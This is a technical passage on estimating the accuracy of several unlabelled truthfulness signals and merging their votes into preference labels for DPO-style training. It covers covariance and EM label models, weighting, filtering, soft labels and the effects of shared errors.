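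Another difficulty is that the square root has a positive and a negative solution. Accuracies of 20%, 30% and 15% would produce the same three products as 80%, 70% and 85%, so votes alone cannot show whether the sources usually pick the more truthful response or the less truthful one. The developer has to make an assumption about the panel. *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* (Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger, 2014) assumes that more than half of the sources are better than chance. FlyingSquid instead picks the solution in which the J values add up to a positive number.

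These rules can give opposite answers. Suppose the true accuracies are 30%, 40% and 85%. The J values are then −0.4, −0.2 and 0.7, and the mirror image has accuracies of 70%, 60% and 15%. The majority rule picks the mirror image, which reverses every label. The sum rule picks the true solution, because −0.4 − 0.2 + 0.7 is just above zero. Some real sources are worse than chance. Two of the probes that von Klinski and colleagues tested ranked false answers above true ones when both followed the same role-play prompt. Knowing whether one source is better or worse than chance shows the sign of J for all the others. A source with 85% accuracy would get more than half of ten randomly chosen pairs right 99% of the time, so checking ten pairs by hand would nearly always be enough.

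The method also assumes that one response in each pair is more truthful than the other. If the two responses are equally truthful in a fifth of the pairs, and the sources vote at random on those, all three products shrink by a fifth. The probe's estimated accuracy then drops from 80% to 77%, even though its accuracy on the other pairs is unchanged.

### Unequal classes and unequal error rates

So far each source has had the same accuracy for both classes. A language-model judge that tends to favour whichever response comes first has a different accuracy for each. Say its sensitivity is 90% and its specificity is 70%. Its J is then 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6, and its votes average +0.2 instead of zero. If a second judge has the same rates, their mean product is 0.40, although J₁J₂ is only 0.36. The extra 0.04 comes from both judges voting +1 too often, not from their accuracy.

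Subtracting each source's average vote before multiplying removes it. The mean product then becomes a covariance, for which Parisi, Strino and colleagues (2013), in *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data*, proved that

Cov(λᵢ, λⱼ) = (1 − b²) JᵢJⱼ

Here b is the class imbalance, the share of items with Y = +1 minus the share with Y = −1. For a collection of single responses, b is usually unknown, and it changes whenever the model that writes the responses improves. Voting on preference pairs avoids this problem because a coin toss decides which response is A, which makes b zero by construction. The covariance is then JᵢJⱼ, and the triplet calculation works as before.

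Once the developer has the covariances, the average votes reveal how each source's errors divide between the two classes. Let μ be a source's average vote and let v = √(1 − b²) × J, which is what the triplet calculation returns when applied to covariances. Jaffe and colleagues showed that

sensitivity = ½ (1 + μ + v √((1 − b)/(1 + b)))

specificity = ½ (1 − μ + v √((1 + b)/(1 − b)))

For the judge on randomly ordered pairs, b = 0 and both square roots equal 1. The formulas give ½(1 + 0.2 + 0.6) = 90% and ½(1 − 0.2 + 0.6) = 70%, which are the correct values.

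The two square roots are inverses of each other, so they differ when the classes are unequal. Suppose a source with the same sensitivity and specificity judges single responses, 80% of them true. Then b = 0.6, μ = 0.56 and v = 0.48, and the square roots are 0.5 and 2. The formulas again return 90% and 70%. Using 0.5 in both formulas would give a specificity of 34%, and the developer would wrongly conclude that the source accepts most false responses.

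If b is unknown, the votes of three sources taken together can supply it. With conditional independence among all three, the average of the three-way product is

E[(λ₁ − μ₁)(λ₂ − μ₂)(λ₃ − μ₃)] = −2b(1 − b²) J₁J₂J₃

This quantity is a third moment, which measures lopsidedness. When most responses are true, the outputs of accurate sources all fall far below their averages on the few false ones, and the product of three negative deviations is negative. Dividing the third moment by v₁v₂v₃ cancels the J values and leaves α = −2b/√(1 − b²), so b = −α/√(4 + α²). In the case above, α is −1.5, so b is 0.6.

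Jaffe and colleagues also estimated b by going through its possible values, calculating the sensitivities and specificities that each one implied, and keeping the value that made the observed votes most probable. In simulations with ten sources, this was more accurate than using third moments, but it requires all the sources to be jointly independent, not just independent in threes. Lee, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *FUSE*, build on the third-moment method to combine language-model verifiers. Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, instead estimate the share of correct responses from a labelled 1% of their data.

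Ten sources have 45 covariances and only ten J values, so picking out triplets one at a time wastes information. Parisi and colleagues use all the covariances together. Arranged in a square table, with one row and one column per source, they have a simple structure:

| | Probe | Consistency | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | – | 0.24 | 0.42 |
| Consistency | 0.24 | – | 0.28 |
| Retrieval | 0.42 | 0.28 | – |

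Apart from its diagonal entry, each row is a multiple of the same list, (0.6, 0.4, 0.7). A table with this pattern throughout is called a rank-one matrix, and the list is its leading eigenvector, up to a scaling factor. The diagonal entries differ because they are each source's own variance, so Parisi and colleagues replace them with estimates. Their spectral method takes logarithms, which turn the products into sums that can be fitted by least squares, and then extracts the eigenvector. Since b scales every entry equally, the method can rank the sources from best to worst even when b is unknown.

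Jaffe and colleagues tested their version on five real datasets, using ten standard classifiers, each trained on 200 different examples. On one dataset, where the task was to separate gamma rays from background noise, weighting the classifiers by their estimated sensitivities and specificities beat Parisi and colleagues' simpler weights by about two percentage points of balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity. Both methods did clearly better than majority voting. Classifiers trained for the same task probably share some errors, so the estimates evidently remain useful under mild violations of independence.

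### Fitting a model to whole vote patterns

Covariances summarise the votes two at a time, whereas an older family of methods uses the complete pattern of votes on each item. These methods look for the source accuracies that make all the observed patterns most probable. Dawid and Skene introduced the first of them in 1979, using an algorithm now known as expectation-maximisation (EM). EM starts from a guess at the labels, usually the majority vote. It then alternates between estimating each source's error rates from the current labels and re-estimating the labels from those error rates.

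1. Update the error rates. Let qₙ be the current probability that Y = +1 for item n. A source's sensitivity is the total q of the items on which it voted +1, divided by the total q of all items. Its specificity is the total of 1 − q over the items on which it voted −1, divided by the total of 1 − q over all items.
2. Update the labels. For each item, multiply together the probabilities of the observed votes if Y = +1, and do the same for Y = −1. Call the results L₊ and L₋. With p as the share of items where Y = +1,

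qₙ = p L₊ / (p L₊ + (1 − p) L₋)

For randomly ordered pairs the developer can fix p at ½. In the running example, with so many pairs that chance variation is negligible, the estimated accuracies develop like this:

| | Probe | Consistency check | Retrieval check |
|---|---|---|---|
| After grading by majority vote | 84.5% | 77.5% | 86.5% |
| After one more round | 81.7% | 72.6% | 84.4% |
| After two more rounds | 81.0% | 71.1% | 84.1% |
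| True accuracy | 80% | 70% | 85% |

Grading sources against the majority vote overestimates their accuracy, because each source's own vote helps determine the majority. The label update corrects for this by making contested labels less certain. For instance, where the retrieval check is outvoted, the majority's choice gets a probability of 75% after the first grading instead of 100%. Later rounds slowly bring the estimates closer to the true values.

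Each round either raises the probability of the observed votes under the model or leaves it unchanged. But the algorithm can stop at a local maximum, where no small change to the estimated accuracies improves the fit but a quite different set would. The result therefore depends on the starting guess. Parisi and colleagues found that their spectral estimate was a better starting point than the majority vote.

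EM in this form takes no account of abstentions, which are common when developers require a minimum gap between scores. Ratner, De Sa and colleagues (2016), in *Data Programming*, gave each source two parameters: β, the chance that it votes at all, and α, the chance that it is right when it does. Whatever the true label, the source is right with probability βα, wrong with probability β(1 − α), and silent with probability 1 − β. Multiplying these terms across sources gives the probability of a vote pattern for each value of Y, and averaging over the two values gives a probability that the developer can compare with the data. In the running example, where nobody abstains, the pattern "probe and consistency check for A, retrieval check for B" has probability

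½ (0.8 × 0.7 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.85) = 0.0675

so it should appear on 6.75% of pairs. Fitting the model means adjusting every α and β until the predicted frequencies match the observed ones as closely as possible. Ratner and colleagues did this by gradient descent. They assumed that both classes are equally common, which random ordering guarantees for preference pairs.

The model also assumes that an abstention carries no information about the true label. This is reasonable for randomly ordered pairs, because a small gap between two scores does not depend on which response is called A. Replacing abstentions with random votes is a mistake, however. When Fu and colleagues did so in their own system, its score fell by 25.6 points.

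Ratner, Bach and colleagues (2017), in *Snorkel*, turned data programming into a general software system and added a third kind of parameter for pairs of sources that tend to vote alike. The model becomes

P(votes, Y) ∝ exp(Σ weights × features)

where the features record whether each source voted, whether its vote matched Y, and whether two related sources voted the same way. The last kind stops the model from counting one piece of evidence twice. Without it, errors can be drastic. Ratner and colleagues describe ten sources, five of them independent and 99% accurate, the other five identical copies of one source that is right half the time. A model that assumes independence would rate the copies at 100% and the good sources at 50%. Álvarez, Mazuelas and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Programmatic Weak Supervision with Confidence Intervals for Label Probabilities*, avoid specifying how sources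 depend on each other and calculate a range for the label probabilities instead.

Estimating accuracies is not always worth the effort. The Snorkel team compared their fitted model's labels with a plain majority vote in five applications, mostly in medicine. The fitted model was more accurate by 7.0 percentage points for radiology reports, 2.8 to 4.9 points in three other applications, and only 0.1 points in the last. If most items receive a single vote, there are few conflicts to resolve. If each item receives dozens of votes from sources that are better than chance on average, the majority is nearly always right. The gains are largest in between, when a typical item has a handful of conflicting votes. A panel of three to ten truthfulness checks falls in this range.

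### Sampling error

These calculations treat the agreement rates as exact, but a developer estimates them from a limited number of pairs. With 1,000 pairs, each mean product has a standard error of about 0.03, which is only about 7% of a product of 0.42 but about half of a product of 0.06.

Suppose the consistency check is right only 55% of the time instead of 70%, so that its J is 0.1. The calculation for the probe becomes

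J₁² = 0.06 × 0.42 / 0.07

which depends on the ratio of two small and noisy numbers. The probe has not changed, but its estimated accuracy is now much less certain. The table gives the standard error of that estimate in percentage points, using the usual large-sample approximation and taking into account that the three products come from the same pairs.

| Consistency check's accuracy | 1,000 pairs | 10,000 pairs |
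|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| 60% | 4.2 | 1.3 |
| 55% | 8.1 | 2.5 |
| (True labels instead of other sources) | 1.3 | 0.4 |

In the original example, estimating the probe's accuracy without labels takes a little over three times as many pairs as estimating it with labels. That is worthwhile when votes cost a fraction of a cent and labels cost dollars. If the consistency check were 55% accurate, estimating without labels would take about 40 times as many pairs.

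The weak source's own accuracy is still easy to estimate. The formula for it divides by the agreement between the two strong sources, which is large and stable, so with 1,000 pairs the estimate has a standard error of about 2 points. A developer can therefore identify a source that is close to chance and, if there are at least three other sources, leave it out of the triplets used to assess them.

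Fu and colleagues proved a general bound on the estimation error. The bound shrinks with the square root of the number of items, as it would with labelled data, but grows with the fifth power of 1/J for the weakest source, so halving that J multiplies the bound by 32. This is a worst case. In the table, lowering accuracy from 70% to 60% halves J but less than doubles the error. The choice of triplets can also matter a lot. Fu and colleagues' system normally takes the mean or median of the estimates from every available triplet. When they instead used one randomly chosen triplet for each source, the system's score fell by 23.8 points on average.

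Adding mediocre sources does not fully solve the problem. *A Minimax Optimal Algorithm for Crowdsourcing* (2016) derives a limit on how accurately any method can estimate reliability from votes alone. The limit depends on the reliability of the three most informative sources and the average reliability of the whole panel. The average probably matters because it determines the sign of the estimates, which shows whether a source is right more often than wrong. A developer with a fixed budget may therefore gain more by improving the third-best source than by adding a tenth.

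The standard errors above assume that each pair is an independent draw, so they can be too small when pairs share responses. Tian and colleagues paired each of ten responses to a prompt with all the others, so a source that scored one response badly could be wrong on up to nine pairs. Their pairs therefore carried less information than the same number of unrelated pairs would. To get realistic standard errors, a developer can randomly resample whole prompts, with all their pairs, and repeat the calculation on each resample.

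## How do several votes become one preference label?

Once the developer has an accuracy estimate for every source, they merge the votes into labels. The sources can vote on single responses or on pairs. In the response-level design, each source votes on every response separately, with +1 for true and −1 for false. The label model then estimates the probability that each response is true, and the response with the higher probability gets the preference label. In the pair-level design, which the running example uses, each source casts one vote on the pair.

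Suppose votes on single responses give A a 90% probability of being true and B a 60% probability. If the two are independent, both are true with probability 54%, both are false with probability 4%, only A is true with probability 36%, and only B with probability 6%. If exactly one is true, it is A with probability 0.36 / 0.42 = 86%. Subtracting log-odds gives the same figure:

σ( ln(0.9/0.1) − ln(0.6/0.4) ) = σ(2.20 − 0.41) = 0.86

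This is the Bradley–Terry formula, with the log-odds of truth as the reward. Pair-level votes only indicate which response is better, so they cannot supply the 54% and the 4%, but they do preserve small differences between scores.

### Which errors cancel in a pair

It helps to write a source's score for a response as a sum:

score(A) = t(A) + c + b · f(A) + noise

Here t is how truthful the response is, c is an error that depends only on the prompt, f is some feature of the response such as its length, and b is how strongly the source reacts to that feature. Subtracting the two scores gives

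score(A) − score(B) = [t(A) − t(B)] + b · [f(A) − f(B)] + noise

The prompt error c has gone, but the feature error remains unless the two responses have the same f.

Suppose 90% of the claims in biography A of an obscure composer are true, and 80% of the claims in biography B. Few web pages mention the composer, so the retrieval check fails to support many true claims and scores both biographies 0.3 too low, at 0.6 and 0.5. A still wins the vote, whereas a response-level source that accepts only scores above 0.7 would reject both and could not show which is better. But if A also contains ten extra claims about minor details, which are harder to find, its score may drop another 0.15, and B would win the vote by 0.5 to 0.45.

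Tone and number of claims can cause the same kind of error. When pairs are randomly ordered, a source biased toward short responses still has equal sensitivity and specificity, and its bias looks like random error in the agreement rates. A developer can check for this bias by counting how often each source votes for the longer response.

A language-model judge that reads both responses side by side seems especially prone to such errors. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) had four open models judge pairs of chatbot answers. They rewrote the losing answer to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering, with instructions not to change its content. The side-by-side verdict flipped in about 35% of cases, but when the judges scored each answer separately, the order flipped in only 9%. On pairs that followed formatting instructions equally well, separate scores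 tied 85–93% of the time, while side-by-side judges called a tie in only 2–7%. Separate scoring still penalised answers that broke an instruction, even when they sounded assertive, so its stability is probably not just insensitivity. None of these tests concerned factual accuracy. However, *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) cites evidence that responses written to fool a judge succeed more easily against separate scoring.

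Side-by-side verdicts are noisy as well. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) asked two small OpenAI models to compare the same 29 pairs 50 times each, in random order. On average, 13.6% of verdicts went against the judge's own majority verdict. The responses were deliberately close in quality, and the judges' separate scores for them differed by only 0.19 and 0.36 points out of ten on average. A majority vote needed 11 repeats to match the 50-run verdict 95% of the time. A judge's biases recur in every run, so those 11 repeats amount to one steadier vote rather than 11 separate ones.

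### Ties and pairs with two false responses

When two responses are equally truthful, any choice of winner is arbitrary. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, measured the effect of tied pairs on translation and summarisation. For translation, they sampled 32 versions of each sentence. They paired the best with the worst as a clear preference and the two closest in quality as a tie, marking the slightly better one as the winner. Adding the tied pairs to ordinary DPO lowered quality at nearly every distance from the starting model and kept the policy closer to that model.

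The researchers then gave ties their own probability. In one version, A beats B with probability σ(d − α), where d is the reward gap and α is a threshold. With α = ln 3, two equally good responses each win 25% of the time and tie the other 50%. Training on a tied pair then pulls the gap towards zero. With this change, adding ties no longer lowered quality. For a developer who cares only about truthfulness, dropping ties is simpler and loses little.

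Pairs in which both responses are false are a bigger problem, because training still rewards one of them. Developers can't detect these pairs from pair-level votes alone, so they may also score each response separately, using the comparison to choose the winner but dropping the pair if both scores are very low.

It is unclear whether it helps to drop pairs in which both responses are marked as hallucinated. Chaduvula and colleagues trained five models twice with their own variant of DPO, once on 45,000 pairs and once without the 10,000 that a judge had marked this way. Without those pairs, the hallucination rate was higher in three models and lower in two, never by more than 2.2 percentage points, and the average factuality score improved in four of the five. The researchers conclude that keeping the pairs works better, but their results are too mixed to support this.

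### Weighting the votes

If A is more truthful, a source with accuracy a votes for A with probability a. If B is more truthful, it votes for A with probability 1 − a. A vote for A therefore multiplies the odds in A's favour by a/(1 − a), and a vote for B divides them by the same amount. The odds start at 1 to 1 because a coin toss decided which response is A. With conditional independence, the developer can multiply the factors for all the sources, or add their logarithms:

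ln( P(Y = +1 | votes) / P(Y = −1 | votes) ) = Σᵢ λᵢ ln( aᵢ / (1 − aᵢ) )

Each vote has a weight of ln(a/(1 − a)), where a is the signal's accuracy, and an abstention adds nothing. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013) credits the rule to Nitzan and Paroush, who showed in 1982 that it is the best possible rule if the errors are independent and the accuracies are known.

In the running example, the weights are 1.39 for the probe, 0.85 for the consistency check and 1.73 for the retrieval check. The table shows every possible combination of votes.

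| Votes | Share of pairs | Net weight for the majority | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 48.5% | 3.97 | 98.1% |
| Consistency check dissents | 22.5% | 2.27 | 90.7% |
| Probe dissents | 15.5% | 1.20 | 76.8% |
| Retrieval check dissents | 13.5% | 0.50 | 62.2% |

The majority's total weight always exceeds the minority's, so weighting never changes the winner, and the labels are 88.3% accurate with or without it. The retrieval check could outvote the other two signals only if its accuracy exceeded 90.3%, which would give it a weight above their combined 1.39 + 0.85. Weighting does change the confidence in the labels. A plain majority vote treats all two-to-one splits alike, although the majority is right 91% of the time in one case and 62% in another.

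A source whose accuracy differs between the classes needs two weights. For the judge with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%, a vote for A adds ln(0.9/0.3) = 1.10, and a vote for B adds ln(0.1/0.7) = −1.95. The judge's votes for B count for more because it tends to favour A.

Weighting matters more when one source is much better than the rest. Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, simulated four independent sources with accuracies of 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%. A majority vote with random tie-breaking was right 85.1% of the time, worse than the best source alone, while the weighted vote was right 91.4% of the time. They also proved that the weighted vote beats each individual source unless one source's weight is at least as large as the combined weight of the others.

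The gain was smaller on real data. Four language models predicted the preferred response in UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, and disagreed on 52% of the pairs. Ai and colleagues estimated the models' accuracies without labels. Their weighted vote was right 73.7% of the time, compared with 72.2% for a majority vote and 73.1% for the best single model. Adding four weaker models lowered the weighted vote's accuracy to 72.4% and the majority vote's to 70.2%.

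Estimated accuracies are risky to use when they are close to 100%. A source with an estimated accuracy of 99% gets a weight of 4.60, enough to outvote all three sources in the running example together. If its true accuracy is 90%, the weight should be 2.20. Capping the estimates, for instance at 95%, limits the excess weight.

### Keeping only unanimous pairs

A unanimity filter avoids weights by keeping only the pairs on which all sources agree. In the running example, all three are right on 47.6% of pairs and all three are wrong on 0.9%. The filter therefore keeps 48.5% of pairs, and 98.1% of their labels are correct. From 10,000 pairs, the developer gets 4,850, about 90 of them with wrong labels. The filter discards the other 5,150, although the majority vote would have labelled 79% of them correctly.

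A rough way to compare the options is to count a pair whose label is right with probability p as (2p − 1)² of a perfectly labelled pair. This is reasonable when each pair has only a small effect on the model. By this measure, the filtered set is worth about 4,500 perfectly labelled pairs, the full set with majority labels about 5,900, and the full set with each pair weighted by 2p − 1 about 6,500. The filter looks better if wrong labels do lasting harm, for instance because the policy memorises them over several rounds of training.

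The filter also changes which facts the training set covers. It discards a pair only when at least one source got it wrong, so it discards difficult pairs most often. Suppose half of the pairs concern well-known facts, on which each source is right 95% of the time, and half concern obscure facts, on which each is right 65% of the time. If errors are independent within each half, the filter keeps 86% of the well-known pairs and 32% of the obscure ones, so the share of pairs about obscure facts falls from 50% to 27%.

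Filtering by agreement removes some of the most useful pairs. For example, when the model has learned a misconception, the retrieval check may be the only source that votes for the true response. The filter removes that pair, so the policy learns mostly from pairs on which it was already right. Majority voting does no better, because it labels the pair wrongly. Ye and colleagues trained their summarisation models on pairs filtered by agreement.

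### Training on uncertain labels

The simplest way to use the combined votes is a hard label, which names the winner and discards the probability. DPO then pushes equally hard on a pair with 98% confidence and a pair with 62%. A soft label keeps the probability p that the chosen response is really the better one. The loss becomes an average over both possible labels, where d is the reward gap between the chosen and rejected responses:

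loss = −p log σ(d) − (1 − p) log σ(−d)

The gradient of the loss with respect to d has size |p − σ(d)|, so training stops widening the gap when σ(d) = p, which means d = ln(p/(1 − p)). For labels from the weighted vote, this value equals the net weight in the table above. The policy should therefore end with a gap of 3.97 on unanimous pairs and 0.50 on pairs where only the retrieval check disagrees. With a hard label, the gradient never reaches zero, so training keeps widening the gap.

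Plain soft labels have performed poorly in some experiments. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) reports tests in which a smaller model learned from a large model's estimates of the probability p that one response was better than another. On plans for everyday tasks, the policy trained with hard labels beat GPT-4's plans 66.2% of the time, while the policy trained with plain soft labels beat them 35.7% of the time. Replacing d with (2p − 1)d in the ordinary DPO loss raised the win rate to 72.4%. According to the paper, plain soft labels make the model good at predicting preferences, but its most likely response, which is the one it gives in use, can still be poor.

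These results may not carry over to truthfulness. A judge's 62% can mean that one plan is slightly better, whereas a label model's 62% means a 38% chance that the label is wrong, which is a stronger reason to stop at a small gap. The large model that supplied the probabilities also judged the results.

Confidence weighting multiplies the loss for each pair by a number that reflects how reliable its label is. Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, tested this in March 2026 with very small annotator models of 125 million and 500 million parameters. They trained each annotator on 30% of a human-labelled dataset and had it label the rest. For a pair with annotator scores s₁ and s₂, where s₁ is the higher, the weight is

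C = 2 · (σ(s₁ − s₂) − 0.5)

Since σ(s₁ − s₂) is the probability p that the annotator assigns to its own label, C equals 2p − 1. In the running example, unanimous pairs would get a weight of 0.96, and pairs where only the retrieval vote disagrees with the others would get 0.24.

| Method | Loss | Gradient size at d = 0 | Gap at which training stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard label | −log σ(d) | 0.5 | none |
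| Soft label | −p log σ(d) − (1 − p) log σ(−d) | p − 0.5 | ln(p/(1 − p)) |
| Geometric averaging | −log σ((2p − 1)d) | p − 0.5 | none |
| Confidence weighting | −(2p − 1) log σ(d) | p − 0.5 | none |

The three methods that use p start with the same gradient and differ only as the gap grows. Confidence weighting keeps widening the gap on doubtful pairs, but slowly.

Afzali and colleagues measured how often a separate reward model scored the policy's response higher after preference training than before it. They used human preference data on helpfulness, on harmlessness, and on both together. The table averages the results from these three settings.

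| Training labels | OPT, 1.3 billion parameters | Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 65.7% | 60.4% |
| Small annotator, unweighted | 66.7% | 60.8% |
| Small annotator, most confident 30% of pairs | 70.0% | 66.9% |
| Small annotator, confidence-weighted | 71.8% | 72.7% |

Weighting by confidence beat filtering by confidence in all six settings. Filtering still beat using the full unweighted set, contrary to the rough count for the running example. These annotators agreed with human labels only about 65% of the time, so the pairs that the filter removed had much less reliable labels. The experiments used one run per setting and did not measure truthfulness. They also used one annotator at a time, so they do not show whether probabilities from a label model would work as well.

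### Correcting labels that already exist

Developers often have preference labels for general quality and want to change them only where they conflict with the facts. In January 2026, Chaduvula and colleagues proposed factuality-aware DPO, or F-DPO, for this purpose. A judge gives each response a mark h, 0 for factual and 1 for hallucinated, and the method computes

Δh = h(rejected) − h(chosen)

If Δh is −1, the method swaps the two responses and Δh becomes 1. It then trains with the loss

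loss = −log σ( β(m − λΔh) )

where βm is the usual DPO reward gap and λ is a factuality margin, which the researchers set to 100. When both responses have the same mark, Δh is zero and the loss is ordinary DPO. When only the rejected response is hallucinated, the margin makes the current gap look too small. If β is 0.1, for instance, the gradient starts near 1 instead of 0.5 and does not fall to 0.5 until m reaches 100.

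The training data came from Skywork, a collection of about 80,000 general preference pairs. GPT-4o-mini marked the responses, and a language model added versions of correct answers with two or three errors planted in each. After balancing, the set had 15,000 pairs with two factual responses, 20,000 with one, and 10,000 with none. The table gives hallucination rates for the five models on which the researchers tested the swap and the margin separately.

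| Model | Before training | Standard DPO | Swap only | Margin only | Both (F-DPO) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.2% | 8.0% | 3.6% | 3.2% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4% | 30.2% | 28.0% | 15.0% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2-7B | 18.2% | 23.8% | 17.6% | 15.0% | 8.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 25.8% | 29.0% | 26.0% | 23.4% | 15.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.2% | 9.2% | 6.4% | 8.8% | 6.8% |

The margin had a larger effect than the swap in every model except Gemma-2-9B. In the smaller Gemma-2-2B, F-DPO improved on standard DPO, but the rate was still 11.6%, up from 9.8% before training.

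GPT-4o-mini also did the final scoring, and it had been instructed to mark vague or incomplete answers in the training data as hallucinated. On AlpacaEval's everyday instructions, where errors were already rare, the hallucination rate went from 0.9% to 0.8% for Qwen2.5-14B and from 1.7% to 3.0% for Qwen3-8B. The best independent evidence comes from TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions, which need no judge. Qwen2.5-14B answered 50.0% of them correctly before training, 47.2% after standard DPO and 58.5% after F-DPO.

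Every mark came from one judge, so the study tests how to train on factuality verdicts, not how to combine sources. With several sources, the label model's probability that a response is false could replace the judge's 0 or 1. Δh would then become a fraction, which would shrink the margin on doubtful pairs.

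## What happens when the sources make the same mistakes?

All the estimates so far depend on the sources erring independently. In the running example, the probe is wrong on 20% of pairs and the consistency check on 30%, so both would be wrong on 6% if their errors were independent. Suppose both are instead wrong on 15%, perhaps because they examine the same model, which has learned some falsehoods. Each source is as accurate as before, and the retrieval check still errs independently of the other two.

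### The running example with shared errors

The probe and the consistency check now agree on 80% of pairs instead of 62%, so their mean product rises from 0.24 to 0.60. Their products with the retrieval check stay at 0.42 and 0.28. For the probe, the triplet formula gives

J₁² = 0.60 × 0.42 / 0.28 = 0.90

so J₁ is 0.95 and the probe's estimated accuracy is 97%. The same calculation for all three sources gives these results:

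| Source | True accuracy | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | 80% | 97% |
| Consistency check | 70% | 82% |
| Retrieval check | 85% | 72% |

If errors are assumed to be independent, the probe and the consistency check can agree this often only if both are very accurate. The retrieval check often disagrees with them, so it looks like the worst source when it is actually the best. The shared errors make the estimated product of J for the probe and the consistency check 2.5 times as large, which multiplies the estimated J of each by √2.5 and divides that of the retrieval check by the same amount. Very little overlap is needed to change the ranking. If the probe and the consistency check were both wrong on 7% of pairs instead of 6%, the probe and the retrieval check would already have the same estimated accuracy, 82%.

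The estimated accuracies give weights of 3.64 for the probe, 1.49 for the consistency check and 0.95 for the retrieval check. The probe outweighs the other two combined, so the weighted vote always matches the probe's vote and is right on 80% of pairs. A plain majority vote would be right on 82%, and the retrieval check alone on 85%.

No rule for combining these three votes can beat the retrieval check alone. The other two sources are both right on 65% of pairs and both wrong on 15%, so when they both vote against the retrieval check, their joint vote carries odds of only 0.65/0.15, or 4.3 to 1, compared with 5.7 to 1 for the retrieval check's vote.

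The label model's confidence is also wrong, as the table shows for each combination of votes.

| Votes | Share of pairs | Label model's confidence in its label | Chance that the label is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 57.5% | 99.8% | 96.1% |
| Consistency check dissents | 13.5% | 95.7% | 94.4% |
| Probe dissents | 6.5% | 76.8% | 34.6% |
| Retrieval check dissents | 22.5% | 98.5% | 43.3% |

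The pairs where only the retrieval check disagrees do the most damage. They include the cases where a document contradicts something the model has wrongly learned, and more than half of their labels are wrong. Soft labels and confidence weighting normally reduce the influence of doubtful pairs, but they treat these pairs as nearly certain, so the shared mistake can pass into the reward.

Shared mistakes harm the unanimity filter much less. It keeps 57.5% of pairs, and 96.1% of their labels are correct, compared with 98.1% when all errors were independent. From 10,000 pairs, the developer would get 5,750, of which 225 have wrong labels. The filter still works because the retrieval check remains independent of the other two sources, so a wrong label gets through only if it happens to be wrong on the same pair as they are. If the web repeats many of the model's misconceptions, so that the retrieval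 check is wrong on half of the pairs where the other two are both wrong, and its remaining errors are spread evenly, the accuracy of unanimous labels falls to 89%.

The developer cannot tell from the votes that anything is wrong, because three independent sources with accuracies of 97%, 82% and 72% would produce every combination of votes exactly as often as the real sources do. Expectation-maximisation would therefore converge to the same wrong answer, and collecting more pairs would only make the developer more certain of it.

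A fourth source reveals the conflict but does not resolve it. Suppose the developer adds a source that is 75% accurate and independent of the other three. Of the three triplets that include the probe, two put its accuracy at 97% and one at 80%, so taking the median, as FlyingSquid can do, gives 97%. The votes now fit two explanations equally well:

| | Probe | Consistency check | Retrieval check | Fourth source |
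|---|---|---|---|---|
| If the probe and the consistency check share errors | 80% | 70% | 85% | 75% |
| If the retrieval check and the fourth source share errors | 97% | 82% | 72% | 66% |

Both explanations predict the same frequency for every combination of the four votes, so the developer cannot tell from unlabelled pairs which one is right. The developer needs true labels for some pairs, or a good reason to believe that particular sources share errors. Label models that allow for dependence between sources also need this information.

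### Why sources err together

Widespread errors in text can affect every source, because models train on the same web pages that retrieval checks search. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (Tong, Bai and colleagues, 2026) studies how frequent associations in training data lead to wrong answers. In one example, a model has to choose whether Eric Clapton or Rod Stewart is associated with Warner Bros. Records but not with the act All-Stars. The answer is Stewart, because Clapton was associated with the All-Stars, but the model chose Clapton. The researchers suggest that its training data linked Clapton more strongly to the record label.

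To test this explanation, they continued training three models on facts about 50 pairs of invented people and varied how often one of the facts appeared. The more often the fact appeared, the more the models favoured the person linked to it. On the study's scale of preference, the effect grew from 0.013 to 0.564 in Ministral-3, from 0.028 to 0.232 in Qwen2.5, and from 0.002 to only 0.064 in Llama-3.2. The experiment doesn't show how common such errors are in ordinary use, but it suggests why models from different companies, trained on much the same text, could make the same confident mistake.

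Two sources that examine the same model are even more closely connected. In *From Tokens to Semantics*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) compared semantic entropy with a measure based on the model's probabilities for each token and its alternatives. For 39% to 99% of the questions the model got wrong, depending on the dataset, all the samples had the same meaning, so the semantic entropy was zero. The token measure caught some of these errors, but between 21% and 56% of them had lower token uncertainty than the median correct answer. A measure with no information would give 50%, so on the worst dataset neither measure could distinguish these errors from correct answers.

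*Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) offers a possible reason why sources make the same mistakes. It tested detectors based on perplexity, entropy and surprisal, all of which measure how unexpected a model's words are. The detectors' scores differed little between correct and incorrect answers, but much more between answers that stayed the same when the prompt's format changed and answers that did not. If several sources measure stability in this way, they will agree about false answers that stay the same across formats.

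Developers can also create dependence themselves by using one source to train another. Suppose they label some pairs with the retrieval check, which is 85% accurate, and train a new probe that reproduces its verdict 90% of the time, whether or not the verdict is correct. This probe is right on 78% of pairs (0.85 × 0.9 + 0.15 × 0.1), but its vote adds no information about the truth once the retrieval check has voted. In a panel with the independent consistency check, the mean products are 0.80 for the retrieval check and the probe, 0.28 for the retrieval check and the consistency check, and 0.224 for the probe and the consistency check. The triplet formula then gives

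J² = 0.80 × 0.28 / 0.224 = 1

for the retrieval check, an estimated accuracy of 100%. The probe's estimate is 90%, which is exactly how often it agrees with the check that trained it. The label model has recovered the retrieval check's verdict instead of the truth.

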